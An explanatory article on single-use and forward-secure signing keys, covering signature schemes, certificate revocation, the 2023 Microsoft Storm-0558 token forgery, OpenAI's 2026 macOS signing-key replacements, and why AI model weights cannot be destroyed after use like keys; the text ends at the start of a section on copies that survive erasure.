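# Single-use signing keys for AI model releases, and what they can and cannot protect

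## What signatures protect, and what a stolen key or stolen weights allow

A digital signature is a short piece of data that a publisher computes from a file and a secret key, usually called the signing key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check that the file came from the holder of the signing key and hasn't changed since it was signed. Software companies sign programs and updates this way, businesses sign contracts, and AI developers sign files that they publish or load onto their servers. The protection depends on keeping the signing key secret, because anyone who steals it can sign as its owner.

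Single-use signing keys are one response to that risk. The owner creates an ordinary signing key, signs one thing with it and then destroys it, so a later intruder cannot steal it. Document-signing services and open-source software projects already do this. AI developers must also protect attestation keys and model weights. The processors in their servers contain the attestation keys, which sign reports about a machine's hardware and the software it is running. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Destroying a secret after use helps only if nobody needs it again, and signing keys, attestation keys and weights differ greatly in this respect.

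### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

Signing starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called the file's hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a signer can sign the hash instead of the file itself.

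The signer also needs a key pair, which is two linked numbers called the signing key and the public key. The public key is easy to compute from the signing key, but computing the signing key from the public key is infeasible. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal specification, only the holder of the signing key can produce a signature, and anyone can verify one with the public key. The standard states that the security of the whole system depends on the signer keeping the signing key secret.

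Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, shows how a secret can produce something that the public can check. As Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, specify it, the signing key is 32 bytes of random data, the public key is another 32 bytes and a signature takes 64. The signer hashes the signing key and turns half of the result into a secret number s. The public key is A = sB, where B is a fixed point on a published curve and sB means B added to itself s times. To sign a message M, the signer derives a second secret number r from the message and the other half of the hashed key, and then publishes two values:

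R = rB

S = r + h × s (mod L)

Here h is a hash of R, A and M together, and L is a fixed public prime. The verifier recomputes h and checks whether SB = R + hA. (The standard multiplies both sides by 8, a technicality of the curve.) The two sides agree for a genuine signature because SB = rB + h(sB). If somebody alters the message, h changes and the check fails. The check uses only public quantities and not the signing key, so a signature still verifies after the key no longer exists.

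### Certificates, revocation and timestamps

A public key is only a number, so a verifier needs some evidence that it belongs to the publisher, such as a certificate. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The signer generates a key pair on a protected device and sends the public key to a certificate authority (CA). The CA confirms the signer's identity and returns a certificate, a statement signed with the CA's own key that the public key belongs to that signer. The verifier's computer already holds the certificates of the top-level CAs and checks that a chain of signed certificates links the signer's certificate to one of them. A publisher that doesn't use a CA has to get its public key to users by another route they trust.

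The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and companies whose products rely on their certificates, sets the rules for signing software. Under its *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), a certificate identifies the publisher, not a particular piece of software. The publisher can therefore use one key to sign everything it ships while the certificate lasts, and a thief who copies the key can sign software in the publisher's name. For certificates issued from 1 March 2026, the Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum lifetime from 39 months to 460 days. This shortens the longest period a stolen key could stay useful by about three-fifths.

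If someone discovers that a signing key was stolen, the CA can revoke the certificate so that verifiers no longer trust it. The CA publishes the revocation in a regularly updated signed list or through an online service that verifiers can query. CAs must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that its key was compromised. That evidence may arrive months after the theft, so CAs are also supposed to backdate the revocation if their investigation supports an earlier date.

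Backdating works only if verifiers can tell when the publisher made each signature. The signer's own clock can't prove this, since a thief can set a clock to any date. In *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) define a service that provides this evidence. The publisher sends a hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs both with a key reserved for timestamping. The authority never sees the file itself.

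Suppose a thief copies a key in May and the publisher finds out in August. The CA revokes the certificate as of a date in May. Releases with an April timestamp still verify. Everything with a later timestamp fails, including the publisher's own summer releases, which it has to sign again with a new key. Without timestamps, every signature the publisher ever made with the key can no longer be trusted. In *Establishing Provenance Before Coding*, Schorlemmer, Burmane and colleagues (2024) count this among the burdens of custody. Somebody has to store the key, avoid losing it, keep it from others and hand it on when staff leave.

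Companies usually keep long-lived signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates the key and computes signatures internally, so the key never has to leave. The CA/Browser Forum has required such hardware for code-signing keys since June 2023. A module makes a key hard to copy, but it does far less against an intruder who takes over a computer allowed to send it files for signing, because that intruder can get signatures without copying the key.

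Cooper and colleagues list five threats to a signing system: theft of the signing key, CAs issuing certificates to the wrong party, misplaced trust in keys or certificates, the signing of malicious code, and weak cryptography. Erasing the key after use addresses the first threat and leaves the other four largely unchanged. It may even increase the risk of wrongful issuance, because a publisher that wants a fresh certificate for every release depends on the CA to identify it correctly each time, rather than about once a year.

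### Integrity and origin without secrecy

A signature protects a file's integrity and shows its origin, meaning who controlled the file when it was signed. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, explains that the recipient can check that nobody tampered with the file in transit. A signature does not keep the file secret, because it sits beside the file and leaves it as readable as before. Someone who steals a signed copy of a model's weights has a working model and proof that it is genuine.

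*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) separates the question of who can read a model file from the question of whether it is the file the operator approved. KServe, an open-source platform for running models on clusters of servers, already addresses the first question. Its download component can recognise encrypted model files and decrypt them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed to keep its memory hidden even from the machine's operator.

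The server had no built-in check for weights it fetched from ordinary cloud storage. An attacker who broke into the storage or intercepted the connection could substitute other weights, and the server would load them. Kliukovkin proposes comparing the downloaded bytes with an expected hash or a signature, and finds that hashing the file while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, so the check adds little delay even for very large files. The check would detect substituted weights, but not an attacker who copies the weights and leaves the original unchanged.

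A valid signature also doesn't guarantee quality. Signed software can still have bugs, as Schorlemmer and colleagues point out, and a signer can be dishonest. Likewise, if someone tampered with a model's training data, the developer's signature on the finished weights will still verify.

### Why a key can go and the weights must stay

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has a weights file of about 1 terabyte (TB). An Ed25519 signing key is 32 bytes, about 31 billion times smaller. An intruder could write the key on a scrap of paper, while moving the weights takes time and a good connection. This difference in size matters for defence, but the difference in how they are used matters more.

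The publisher needs the signing key only for the fraction of a second it takes to compute the signature. Verifiers may check the file for years afterward, but they need only the file, the signature, the public key and the certificate. The publisher can therefore destroy the signing key once the file is signed. Newer signing tools, as Schorlemmer and colleagues describe, generate a key for a single signing session and then discard it. A thief who arrives later has to steal a secret that must be kept after signing, such as the login the publisher uses to obtain certificates or the CA's own key.

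A developer cannot erase a model's weights while it still offers the model, because every word the model generates is calculated from them. The machines that run the model must have the weights in usable form throughout that time. Encryption helps protect the weights while they are stored on a disk or sent across a network, but the server has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, and someone has to protect the decryption key.

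An operator who wants to add capacity quickly has a strong reason to leave copies of the weights on as many machines as possible, which is nearly the opposite of erasing a secret after use. Kliukovkin timed how long a new copy of a model service takes to produce its first prediction, using a 140-gigabyte file, the size of a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. It took 40.7 minutes when the server had to download the file from cloud storage again, and 11.7 seconds when the machine still had a copy from an earlier run. At the slower pace, the 1 TB file would need nearly five hours, though a large AI developer presumably has faster links than this test setup.

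### What a thief gains from each secret

A thief who steals a release-signing key can forge releases. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes attackers who steal signing materials to put valid signatures on malware, which can then get past policies that allow only signed code to run. A thief with an AI developer's key could sign a doctored app or altered weights so that they appear to come from the developer. To deliver the forgery, the thief still has to break into a download server or trick people into installing the file.

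Revocation limits the damage once the publisher notices, at least for users whose software checks for it. If a publisher loses control of its keys twice, CA/Browser Forum rules bar any certificate authority that knows of both incidents from issuing the publisher a new certificate, unless the company whose platform relies on the certificates expressly authorises it.

A thief with a stolen attestation key can make false claims about a machine. The key is held inside a processor and signs reports that typically include a hash of the software the machine has loaded. (Software engineers also use "attestation" for a provenance statement, which is signed metadata about how someone built a program and doesn't involve a key inside a processor.) A customer or another server checks the report before sending the machine anything sensitive. With the key, a thief can forge a report for an unprotected computer,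 which will then pass as protected even if it records everything it receives.

The harm depends on what other parties send because they trust the report. The worst case is the decryption key for a model's weights, since a false claim about a machine then leads directly to the theft of the model. The key that signs these reports is also harder to erase than a release-signing key, because the processor needs it to sign a new report whenever a new party wants assurance.

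Someone who steals the 1 TB weights file and has enough hardware can run the model without paying for it and without the developer seeing how it is used. They can also train it further to remove its refusals. Running the model doesn't require a certificate, so the developer has nothing to revoke. The developer can replace a stolen signing key within a day and sign its releases again, but even if it trains a new model, the stolen one will keep working for whoever has the file.

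## Long-lived signing keys exposed at Microsoft and OpenAI

A company can replace a stolen signing key quickly only if it knows about the theft. In 2023 intruders used a Microsoft key for weeks before a customer noticed, and nine months later Microsoft still didn't know how they had obtained it. In spring 2026 OpenAI replaced the signing keys for its macOS apps twice, both times as a precaution. Destroying the key after use would have been practical only for OpenAI, which signed apps occasionally, because Microsoft's key signed logins continuously.

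### Microsoft's 2016 key

The stolen key signed login tokens. When someone logs in to a Microsoft consumer account, an identity service checks who they are and issues a token, a short signed statement naming the user. Outlook and other services verify the signature with the public key and let the user in. Anyone who has the signing key can forge a token for another user without knowing their password.

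The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, traces the forged tokens to Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. From May 2023 the group used them to read mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

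A consumer key should not have worked for government mailboxes. Microsoft had set up a shared address where applications could fetch the public keys for both consumer and business accounts, but it hadn't properly updated the code that checked which kind of account a key was for. The business mail service therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, so Storm-0558 could use the key to access essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

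Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company's business login system automatically rotated its signing keys, regularly replacing each key and withdrawing the old one. The consumer system was more than 20 years old, and staff still rotated its keys by hand. After a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys in 2021. It also had no automatic warning about old keys still in service. The 2016 key therefore still worked more than two years after its planned retirement.

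The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, using a detailed mailbox log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. On 26 June it realised that the intruders were using tokens its identity system had never issued. After Microsoft withdrew the key, investigators could attribute any further attempt to use it to Storm-0558.

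Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider who copied the key at its creation and a quantum computer powerful enough to break the cryptography. In September 2023 it said the most probable explanation was that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and a snapshot of its memory had carried the key onto the corporate network, where Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account in 2021. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a snapshot containing the key, but it didn't correct the public account until March 2024.

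The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 got the key. It could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. Microsoft also lacked the logs that might have settled the question. The Board recommends that cloud companies keep records of access to a key for as long as it is in use and for at least two years after it expires. A key that stays in service for seven years would need at least nine years of records.

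### Rotation for a key in constant use

Microsoft could not have destroyed this key after one signature, because the identity service has to sign tokens continuously. In principle it could create a new key pair for every token, but each new public key would need a certificate. The key that signed those certificates would then be in constant use, and a thief would target it instead.

Frequent rotation suits this kind of work better. The Board suggests replacing such keys automatically, for example once a month. If Storm-0558 copied the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, a monthly schedule would have made it useless long before May 2023. Even a key stolen on its first day of use would have worked for only about a month, so the group would have needed a second key to keep forging tokens for six weeks. It is impossible to say how hard a second theft would have been without knowing how the first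 one happened. An intruder with lasting access to the signing system could have copied each new key.

When a signing key is rotated, the services that check signatures must also stop trusting the old key. By the time the forgeries appeared, Microsoft was no longer supposed to be signing new tokens with the 2016 key. Erasing its own copy then would not have helped, because the thief also had a copy and the mail service still trusted the matching public key.

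Other cloud companies limit the damage from a stolen key in different ways. The Board found that Google records as many of its login tokens as possible in a database when it issues them. A forged token with a valid signature fails because it has no entry in the database. This method doesn't work for outside services that accept a cloud company's logins. Amazon's customers use a secret to derive narrowly limited signing keys, and each signature authorises one specific action. This is closer to single use, but the customer still has to protect the original secret.

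Microsoft has since adopted several of these protections. Its *Securing our future* (2025) describes moving the token-signing keys for consumer and business accounts to hardware security modules and rotating them automatically. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) reports that the company also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which are cloud servers running inside a trusted execution environment. By November 2025, it had also moved about 95% of the machines that sign business logins, according to Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*.

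### OpenAI's exposed signing workflow

OpenAI needs to sign its macOS apps only when it publishes a new version. In early 2026 it used the same certificate to sign ChatGPT Desktop, its browser Atlas and its coding tools Codex and Codex CLI. An automated workflow on GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software, signed the apps.

On 31 March 2026 this workflow downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to the company's signing certificate and notarization material. Developers often use "certificate" for a file that also contains the signing key; the certificate itself is public and of no use to a thief. Notarization is Apple's malware check for Mac apps distributed outside its App Store.

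OpenAI blamed a misconfigured workflow. The workflow identified a component by a movable version label instead of a hash, which would have tied it to one exact version of the code. It also set no minimum age for new packages, so a version could be used as soon as it was published.

OpenAI investigated with help from an outside forensics firm and concluded that the malicious code had probably not captured the signing key, partly because of when the code ran and when the workflow loaded the key. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. It also reviewed every notarization under the old certificate and found no unexpected ones.

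Still, OpenAI could not be certain that the key was safe, so it treated the key as compromised, signed new versions with a different one, and announced on 10 April that it would revoke the old certificate on 8 May.

OpenAI delayed revoking the old certificate because revocation would also affect genuine apps. In the meantime, it stopped new notarizations under that certificate, so macOS would block a newly signed fake app unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. All macOS users had four weeks to update. From 8 May, macOS was to block new downloads and launches of apps signed with the old certificate, and OpenAI warned that older versions might stop working. Users on other platforms didn't need to act.

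According to Apple's *Developer ID certificates*, which covers Mac software distributed outside the App Store, users can no longer install an app signed with a revoked certificate or open copies they already have. The CA/Browser Forum's procedure for backdating a revocation can spare releases timestamped before the revocation date. OpenAI's plan had no such exception, so even versions it had signed long before 31 March needed replacing.

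### A second replacement in May

Five days after that deadline, OpenAI asked macOS users to update again. Malware from a compromised TanStack package, another open-source component, had infected two employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers copied a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories the two employees could access.

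Those repositories also contained signing certificates, and OpenAI listed its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android keys as affected. It did not say whether the signing keys were among the credentials the attackers copied. As a precaution, it replaced the certificates and planned to revoke the old macOS one on 12 June. It had found no malware signed with any of its certificates.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI began adding protections for the credentials in its build systems and setting a minimum age for new packages, but the two infected computers had not yet received the settings that would have stopped the download.

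### What single-use keys would have changed at OpenAI

If OpenAI had created a new key for each release and erased it afterwards, the attackers in May would have found no old signing keys in the repositories. They might still have found a login for obtaining the next certificate, but OpenAI could have changed that login without affecting any published app. The signatures on existing releases would have stayed valid, so the breach would not have forced macOS users to update.

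Single-use keys would have helped less in the March incident, because the malicious code ran inside the workflow that signed the apps. Keys from earlier releases would already have been erased, but if the code had been running at the moment of signing, it could have copied the new key or requested a signature on a file the attackers chose. Erasing the original key afterwards would not have undone either. A certificate limited to one file or a few minutes would have made the copied key nearly useless, but a signature on a malicious file would still have verified until someone revoked the certificate.

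Single-use keys would also have made the cleanup much smaller, because OpenAI would have had to distrust only what the workflow signed while the malicious code was present. Earlier releases, each with its own certificate, could have kept working. OpenAI could have revoked a suspect certificate at once instead of giving every macOS user four weeks to update.

The notarization credentials would have remained a separate risk. OpenAI needs them for each new release, and a thief with them could try to get a fake app through Apple's check. But notarization records also helped OpenAI look for misuse, because an unexpected submission would have been a warning sign. Microsoft's mail service, by contrast, accepted forged tokens without checking whether Microsoft had issued them.

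### What Apple and the certificate industry allow

Apple's current rules don't let a developer use a separate key for every Mac release. A developer can create at most five certificates for signing apps distributed outside the App Store, and only the Account Holder, the person in charge of the developer account, can create them. Each certificate lasts five years, according to Apple's *Developer ID*. A company that used one certificate per release would run out after five releases, and revoking an old certificate to make room would disable the app signed with it.

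The main obstacle is Apple's limit on the number of certificates. Its expiry rules would suit single-use keys well, because an app normally keeps working after its certificate expires, as long as the certificate was valid when the app was signed. The developer could therefore erase the key and let the certificate expire without affecting users.

The usual advice to Mac developers is to keep their signing key safe and hold on to it. *The Care and Feeding of Developer ID*, an unofficial guide by Quinn, an Apple support engineer, recommends creating as few of these keys as possible, restricting access to them and keeping a backup. Developers can also let Apple store the key. Apple's *Cloud-managed certificates* describes a system in which Apple manages the certificates remotely and creates a replacement when a signing request arrives within 90 days of expiry. However, somebody who takes over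 an authorised account may still be able to request signatures.

The CA/Browser Forum's rules for publicly trusted code-signing certificates, such as those on Windows software, are more compatible with short-lived keys. They limit certificates to 460 days, about a quarter of Apple's five years. Microsoft proposed the reduction to 460 days, and seven certificate issuers voted for it, with two abstaining. The rules set no minimum, so an issuer can offer certificates that last only a few days.

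The Forum's hardware requirement is a bigger constraint. Before it took effect, a publisher could create an ordinary code-signing key in software, which made the key easy to copy, as Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022) points out. Now a build server can't create a key in its own memory, even if it erases the key a second later. The CA/Browser Forum (2022) allows cloud services that keep keys in certified hardware, so a publisher doesn't have to buy its own device.

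OpenAI's May announcement is slightly puzzling because a Windows key that complied with these rules should not have been in a code repository. OpenAI did not explain this, but the repository may have contained a login for a cloud signing service, or the rules may not have covered the affected key.

### Certificates that last three days

Microsoft sells a signing service, Artifact Signing (formerly Trusted Signing), that comes closer to single use. According to Microsoft's *Trusted Signing certificate management*, the service renews a customer's certificate every day, and each certificate is valid for 72 hours. Microsoft keeps the signing keys in hardware modules, and customers cannot export them. A customer can sign many files under the same certificate, so the service limits how long a key is used but does not create a separate key for every file.

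Daily renewal makes revocation much more precise. If a customer signs malware on Tuesday, Microsoft can revoke Tuesday's certificate without affecting files signed on Monday or Wednesday. Each signature needs a timestamp to remain valid after the certificate expires. Because the certificate changes every day, Microsoft includes a permanent customer identifier in each one so that a company's security policy can still recognise the publisher.

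Short certificate lifetimes don't stop Microsoft from issuing certificates to criminals. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that obtained more than a thousand certificates through Microsoft's signing service, very likely using stolen identities from the United States and Canada. The group had signed malware for other criminals since at least May 2025, charging them thousands of dollars. One customer used the group to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers that opened a back door on victims' computers, and in some cases the customer then installed ransomware.

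Fox Tempest passed the identity check and received certificates that looked legitimate, so it didn't have to steal anyone's signing key. The group could use each certificate for only 72 hours, but malware with a valid timestamp could keep passing signature checks after that. Microsoft revoked more than a thousand of the certificates and, in May 2026, disrupted the group's signing service.

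## One-time signatures, forward-secure signatures and the erasure of keys

Microsoft's 72-hour certificates don't limit the number of files a customer can sign. Even a key that its owner destroys after one release is usually an ordinary key, so only the owner's policy prevents a second signature. Cryptographers have designed schemes with stricter limits. A one-time signature scheme is safe for only one message, because every signature publishes part of the key. A forward-secure scheme keeps replacing the signing key, so a thief who steals today's key can't forge signatures for earlier periods. Both still depend on the owner erasing secrets, which outsiders can rarely check.

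### Lamport's one-time signatures

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport devised the best-known one-time scheme in the 1970s. It needs nothing more than a hash function and a source of random numbers. With a 256-bit hash such as SHA-256, it works like this:

1. The signer generates 256 pairs of random values, each 32 bytes long. These 512 values are the signing key, 16 kilobytes (KB) in total.
2. The signer hashes each value separately and publishes the 512 results as the public key, which is also 16 KB.
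3. To sign a file, the signer hashes it and goes through the 256 bits of the result. Where the bit is 0, the signer reveals the first value of the matching pair, and where it is 1, the second. The 256 revealed values are the signature, 8 KB in all.
4. The verifier hashes the file to see which value of each pair the signer should have revealed, hashes the values in the signature, and compares the results with the public key.

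A different file has a different hash, so a forger would need at least one value that the signer has kept secret. The public key contains only the hash of that value, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the value from its hash. The drawback is that the signature is 128 times as long as an Ed25519 signature.

Releasing a signature makes half of the signing key public. The signer should then destroy the other half, because a thief who found it could combine it with the published half and sign anything. The one-time rule restricts the signer but does not protect against someone who copies the whole key, before or after its one permitted use.

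### What a second signature gives away

For example, if a signer uses the same Lamport key to sign two hashes shortened to four bits, 0110 and 0011, the signatures together reveal both secret values for the second and fourth positions. A forger can then combine these values to sign 0010 or 0111, which the signer never approved, but still can't change the 0 in the first position or the 1 in the third.

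With 256 positions the damage is more gradual. Two random hashes differ in about half their bits, so after two signatures about 128 positions still have a secret value. Each further signature reveals the secret value at about half of the remaining positions, which leaves about 64 after the third. A forger can write a malicious file and keep changing something harmless in it, such as a comment, until its hash can be signed using only revealed values. A random hash has a one-in-two chance of meeting this condition at each position that still has a secret value, so 64 such positions mean about 2^64 attempts.

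| Signatures with the same key | Positions that still constrain a forger | Attempts needed for a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 2^256 |
| 2 | about 128 | about 2^128 |
| 3 | about 64 | about 2^64 |
| 4 | about 32 | about 2^32 |

The Crypto Stack Exchange question-and-answer thread *Lamport signature how many signatures are needed to forge a signature* estimates that a determined attacker could make 2^64 attempts. A home computer can easily make 2^32, or about 4 billion.

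These figures assume that the attacker cannot influence what the signer signs. If the signer signed messages without hashing them first, an attacker could obtain the entire key by asking for signatures on a message of all zeros and another of all ones. Hashing makes this much harder, but an attacker can still gain something by trying many messages. One contributor found that about 16,000 candidates are enough to find a message whose hash differs from an earlier message's hash at about 160 positions instead of 128, which leaves about 96 constrained positions.

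An ordinary key has no such limit, although there is a one-time secret inside each of its signatures. In Ed25519, the signer publishes S = r + h × s, where s is the long-term secret and r is a fresh secret for that message. If a faulty program used the same r for two different messages, anyone could subtract one signature from the other and solve for the long-term secret:

s = (S₁ − S₂) / (h₁ − h₂) (mod L)

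Ed25519 avoids this by calculating r from the message itself. Signing a second file by mistake with an ordinary single-use key therefore breaks a rule but doesn't make its signatures easier to forge, whereas the same mistake permanently weakens a Lamport key.

### Shorter signatures with hash chains

Lamport signatures are long because each revealed value covers a single bit. Robert Winternitz's variant covers several bits with each value by hashing a secret repeatedly. The NIST standard *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The signer writes the file's hash in hexadecimal, whose digits run from 0 to F (15), and picks a random secret x for each digit. Hashing x 15 times gives the public value for that position. To sign a 6, the signer reveals the result of hashing x six times. The verifier hashes this nine more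 times and checks that the result matches the public value.

This alone would be easy to abuse, because anyone who sees the value for a 6 can hash it once more to get the value for a 7. The signer therefore also signs a checksum, the sum of 15 minus each digit. For a shortened hash of 63F1E90B, the checksum is 9 + 12 + 0 + 14 + 1 + 6 + 15 + 4 = 61, or 3D in hexadecimal. If a forger raises the first digit from 6 to 7, the checksum falls to 3C, and the forger would have to reverse the hash function to get from the value for D to the value for C.

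A full SHA-256 hash has 64 hexadecimal digits, and the checksum adds three more. The signature therefore contains 67 values and takes up 2,144 bytes, about a quarter the size of a Lamport signature.

Winternitz keys tolerate reuse far less well. After two signatures, a forger can sign any hash if each of its digits, including the checksum digits, is at least as large as the smaller of the two signed digits in that position. In *Oops, I did it again revisited; another look at reusing one-time signatures*, Fluhrer (2023) calculated how much computation a forgery would take for many random pairs of hashes.

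An earlier analysis estimated about 2^35 attempts for the version described above, but it wrongly treated the checksum digits as independent of the others. Fluhrer's average was higher, but only 1.4% of pairs would have required 2^80 attempts or more. That version was still the strongest of the five tested. In another version, with longer chains and shorter signatures, about a fifth of the pairs allowed a forgery within 2^40 attempts, roughly a trillion. A Lamport key would still require about 2^128 attempts after the same mistake.

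### Many one-time keys under one public key

A publisher that used a separate one-time key for each release would have to give its users a new public key every time. Ralph Merkle found a way around this in the late 1970s. The signer creates many one-time key pairs in advance and uses a tree of hashes to combine their public keys into a single short one.

Suppose the signer creates eight key pairs, numbered 0 to 7. The signer hashes each public key, then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two together. The final 32-byte value, called the root, is the only public key that users need beforehand.

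When the signer uses key 2, the signature includes that one-time public key and three hashes from the tree: the hash of key 3, the combined hash of keys 0 and 1, and the combined hash of keys 4 to 7. The verifier hashes key 2 and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If this reproduces the root, key 2 was one of the original eight. Doubling the number of keys adds one hash to each signature, so with a tree of about a million keys, each signature includes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

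NIST's standard approves two schemes of this kind, Leighton–Micali Signatures (LMS) and the eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme (XMSS). The largest single LMS tree allows about 33.5 million signatures. A large quantum computer would break Ed25519 and the other schemes in NIST's older signature standard, but cryptographers expect hash functions to remain secure. NIST intends LMS and XMSS mainly for updates to devices that will stay in use for decades and whose signature-checking code is hard to replace.

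A program can derive a million signing keys from one short random value, the seed, so the signer doesn't have to store them separately. A counter records which key comes next. Each key signs only once, but the seed has to last as long as the public key, so the signer still has a long-lived secret to protect. If the signer keeps the original seed throughout that time, a thief who copies it can recreate every key in the tree, including those already used.

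A publisher that erases an ordinary key after each release has no seed to protect, only the login it uses to get a certificate for each new key. A Merkle tree avoids the repeated certificates, but the publisher has to protect the seed and keep the counter correct.

### How a backup can reuse a key

Keeping the counter correct is difficult. Suppose an operator backs up a signing machine on Monday, when the next unused key is number 40. During the week the machine signs five files with keys 40 to 44, and then its disk fails. The operator restores Monday's backup, and the machine signs the next file with key 40 again. An attacker who collects the two signatures made with key 40 may be able to forge a third without stealing any keys.

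Wiggers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hash-based Signatures* that copying a virtual machine causes the same problem, because both copies start from the same counter. A power cut can also cause it, because many operating systems hold new data in temporary memory before writing it to the disk. If the machine releases a signature and loses power before the new counter is on the disk, it will restart with the old one.

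NIST's standard therefore requires the signing device to store the new counter permanently before it releases a signature. A crash between those two steps then wastes a key instead of causing it to be used twice. The device must be a hardware module that never exports its secret keys, even in encrypted form, which rules out ordinary backups.

This makes accidental reuse less likely, but if the module breaks, its keys are lost. Cooper, Apon and colleagues suggest using several modules. The first uses its one-time keys to sign the roots of trees in the others, which sign the files. Users still need only one public key, but each signature now contains two one-time signatures and is nearly twice as long. If the first module fails, the others can keep signing, but it can no longer approve replacements for them. Wiggers and colleagues add that such modules usually last 5 to 10 years, while a car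 or satellite may need its keys for 20 years or more.

Some companies objected to the ban on exporting keys. In *Update on SP 800-208*, Moody (2024) announced that NIST planned to revise the standard to allow export, with measures to limit the risk.

Wiggers and colleagues describe a backup that avoids key reuse. The operator creates spare trees, each from its own seed, and has the main tree sign their roots in advance. The operator then moves the seeds to offline storage and deletes them from the module. None of the spare trees has signed a file, so restoring one can't reuse a key that has already signed. When the operator restores a spare, they must also delete its seed from the backup, or a later restoration could use the same tree again.

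Software publishers can more simply tie each key to a version number, so that version 1 always gets key 1 and version 2 always gets key 2. If a release fails halfway, the publisher skips that version number. Every signature shows which key the publisher used, so anyone with a complete public record of the signatures could also detect reuse.

Most software doesn't need one-time or forward-secure signatures. Wiggers and colleagues recommend stateless schemes for most purposes, including the hash-based SLH-DSA. With a stateless scheme, the signer has no counter to lose track of but has to keep a long-lived signing key.

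### Forward-secure signatures

A publisher that has to store a secret can at least limit what a thief could do with it. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proposed forward-secure signatures in a 1997 talk, adapting an idea that Adam Back had suggested for encryption the year before. He later wrote up the proposal in *Two Remarks on Public Key Cryptology* (Anderson, 2002).

The owner divides the life of a key into periods, such as months. The public key stays the same throughout, but at the end of each period the owner calculates the next signing key from the current one and destroys the current one:

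s(i+1) = g(s(i)), then erase s(i)

Here s(i) is the signing key for period i, and g is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Each signature includes its period number, which the verifier uses with the public key to check the signature.

Bellare and Miner (1999), in *A forward-secure digital signature scheme*, turned this into a practical scheme with a security proof. Their signing key contains several secret numbers, and the owner updates each by squaring it:

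s(i+1) = s(i)² (mod N)

N is the product of two large primes, which the owner erases after creating the key, and "mod N" means taking the remainder after division by N. With N = 77 and a first key of 2, the keys for four months would be 2, 4, 16 and 25. Squaring once more gives 9, which the owner publishes at the start as part of the public key. Anyone can square 16 to get 25, but going back from 25 to 16 requires finding the right square root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a large N without the two primes. Bellare and Miner proved that their scheme is forward-secure if factoring N is infeasible, under the common simplifying assumption that the hash function is perfectly random.

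Suppose a thief copies the key in May. The thief can forge signatures for May and, because g is public, calculate the keys for June and every later month, but can't calculate April's key. Once the publisher discovers the theft, it has to withdraw trust from May onward and re-sign its genuine releases from that period with a new key. Older releases still verify, even without a timestamp authority to show when the publisher signed them, because the thief can't forge signatures for April or earlier.

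This would not have helped Microsoft in 2023, because Storm-0558 forged new login tokens and had no reason to backdate them. It would have suited OpenAI's situation better. With monthly keys, OpenAI could have rejected all signatures from March onward and kept the versions it signed before March working, if Apple's software could check this kind of signature.

Anderson thought "backward security" was a better name, because the method mainly protects the past. He suggested that owners could also protect the future by keeping the material for later keys offline, so that a thief who broke into the signing machine would get only the current period's key.

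A publisher can get the same protection with ordinary keys. It creates twelve key pairs, uses a master key to sign a certificate for each month, and then destroys the master key. At the end of each month it destroys that month's key. But it has to store every future key, and someone who steals them all can sign for the rest of the year.

Later designs reduce this burden. According to *New Methods and Abstractions for RSA Based Forward Secure* (2022), one family arranges ordinary signatures in a tree, and signature size grows with the logarithm of the number of periods. A thousand periods need about ten levels of the tree, and a million need about twenty. Another family relies on specific mathematical problems, such as those behind RSA, and is more efficient.

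Shorter periods leave less for a thief to forge. If each period covers only one signature, the publisher erases a key after every release, just as it would with single-use keys. Unlike a single-use key, though, a forward-secure key always has a successor, which the publisher has to store until the next release and which a thief could steal in the meantime.

### Copies that survive erasure

All these methods depend on the owner destroying the old key. A 32-byte signing key takes almost no time to overwrite, but computers make copies that their users never see.

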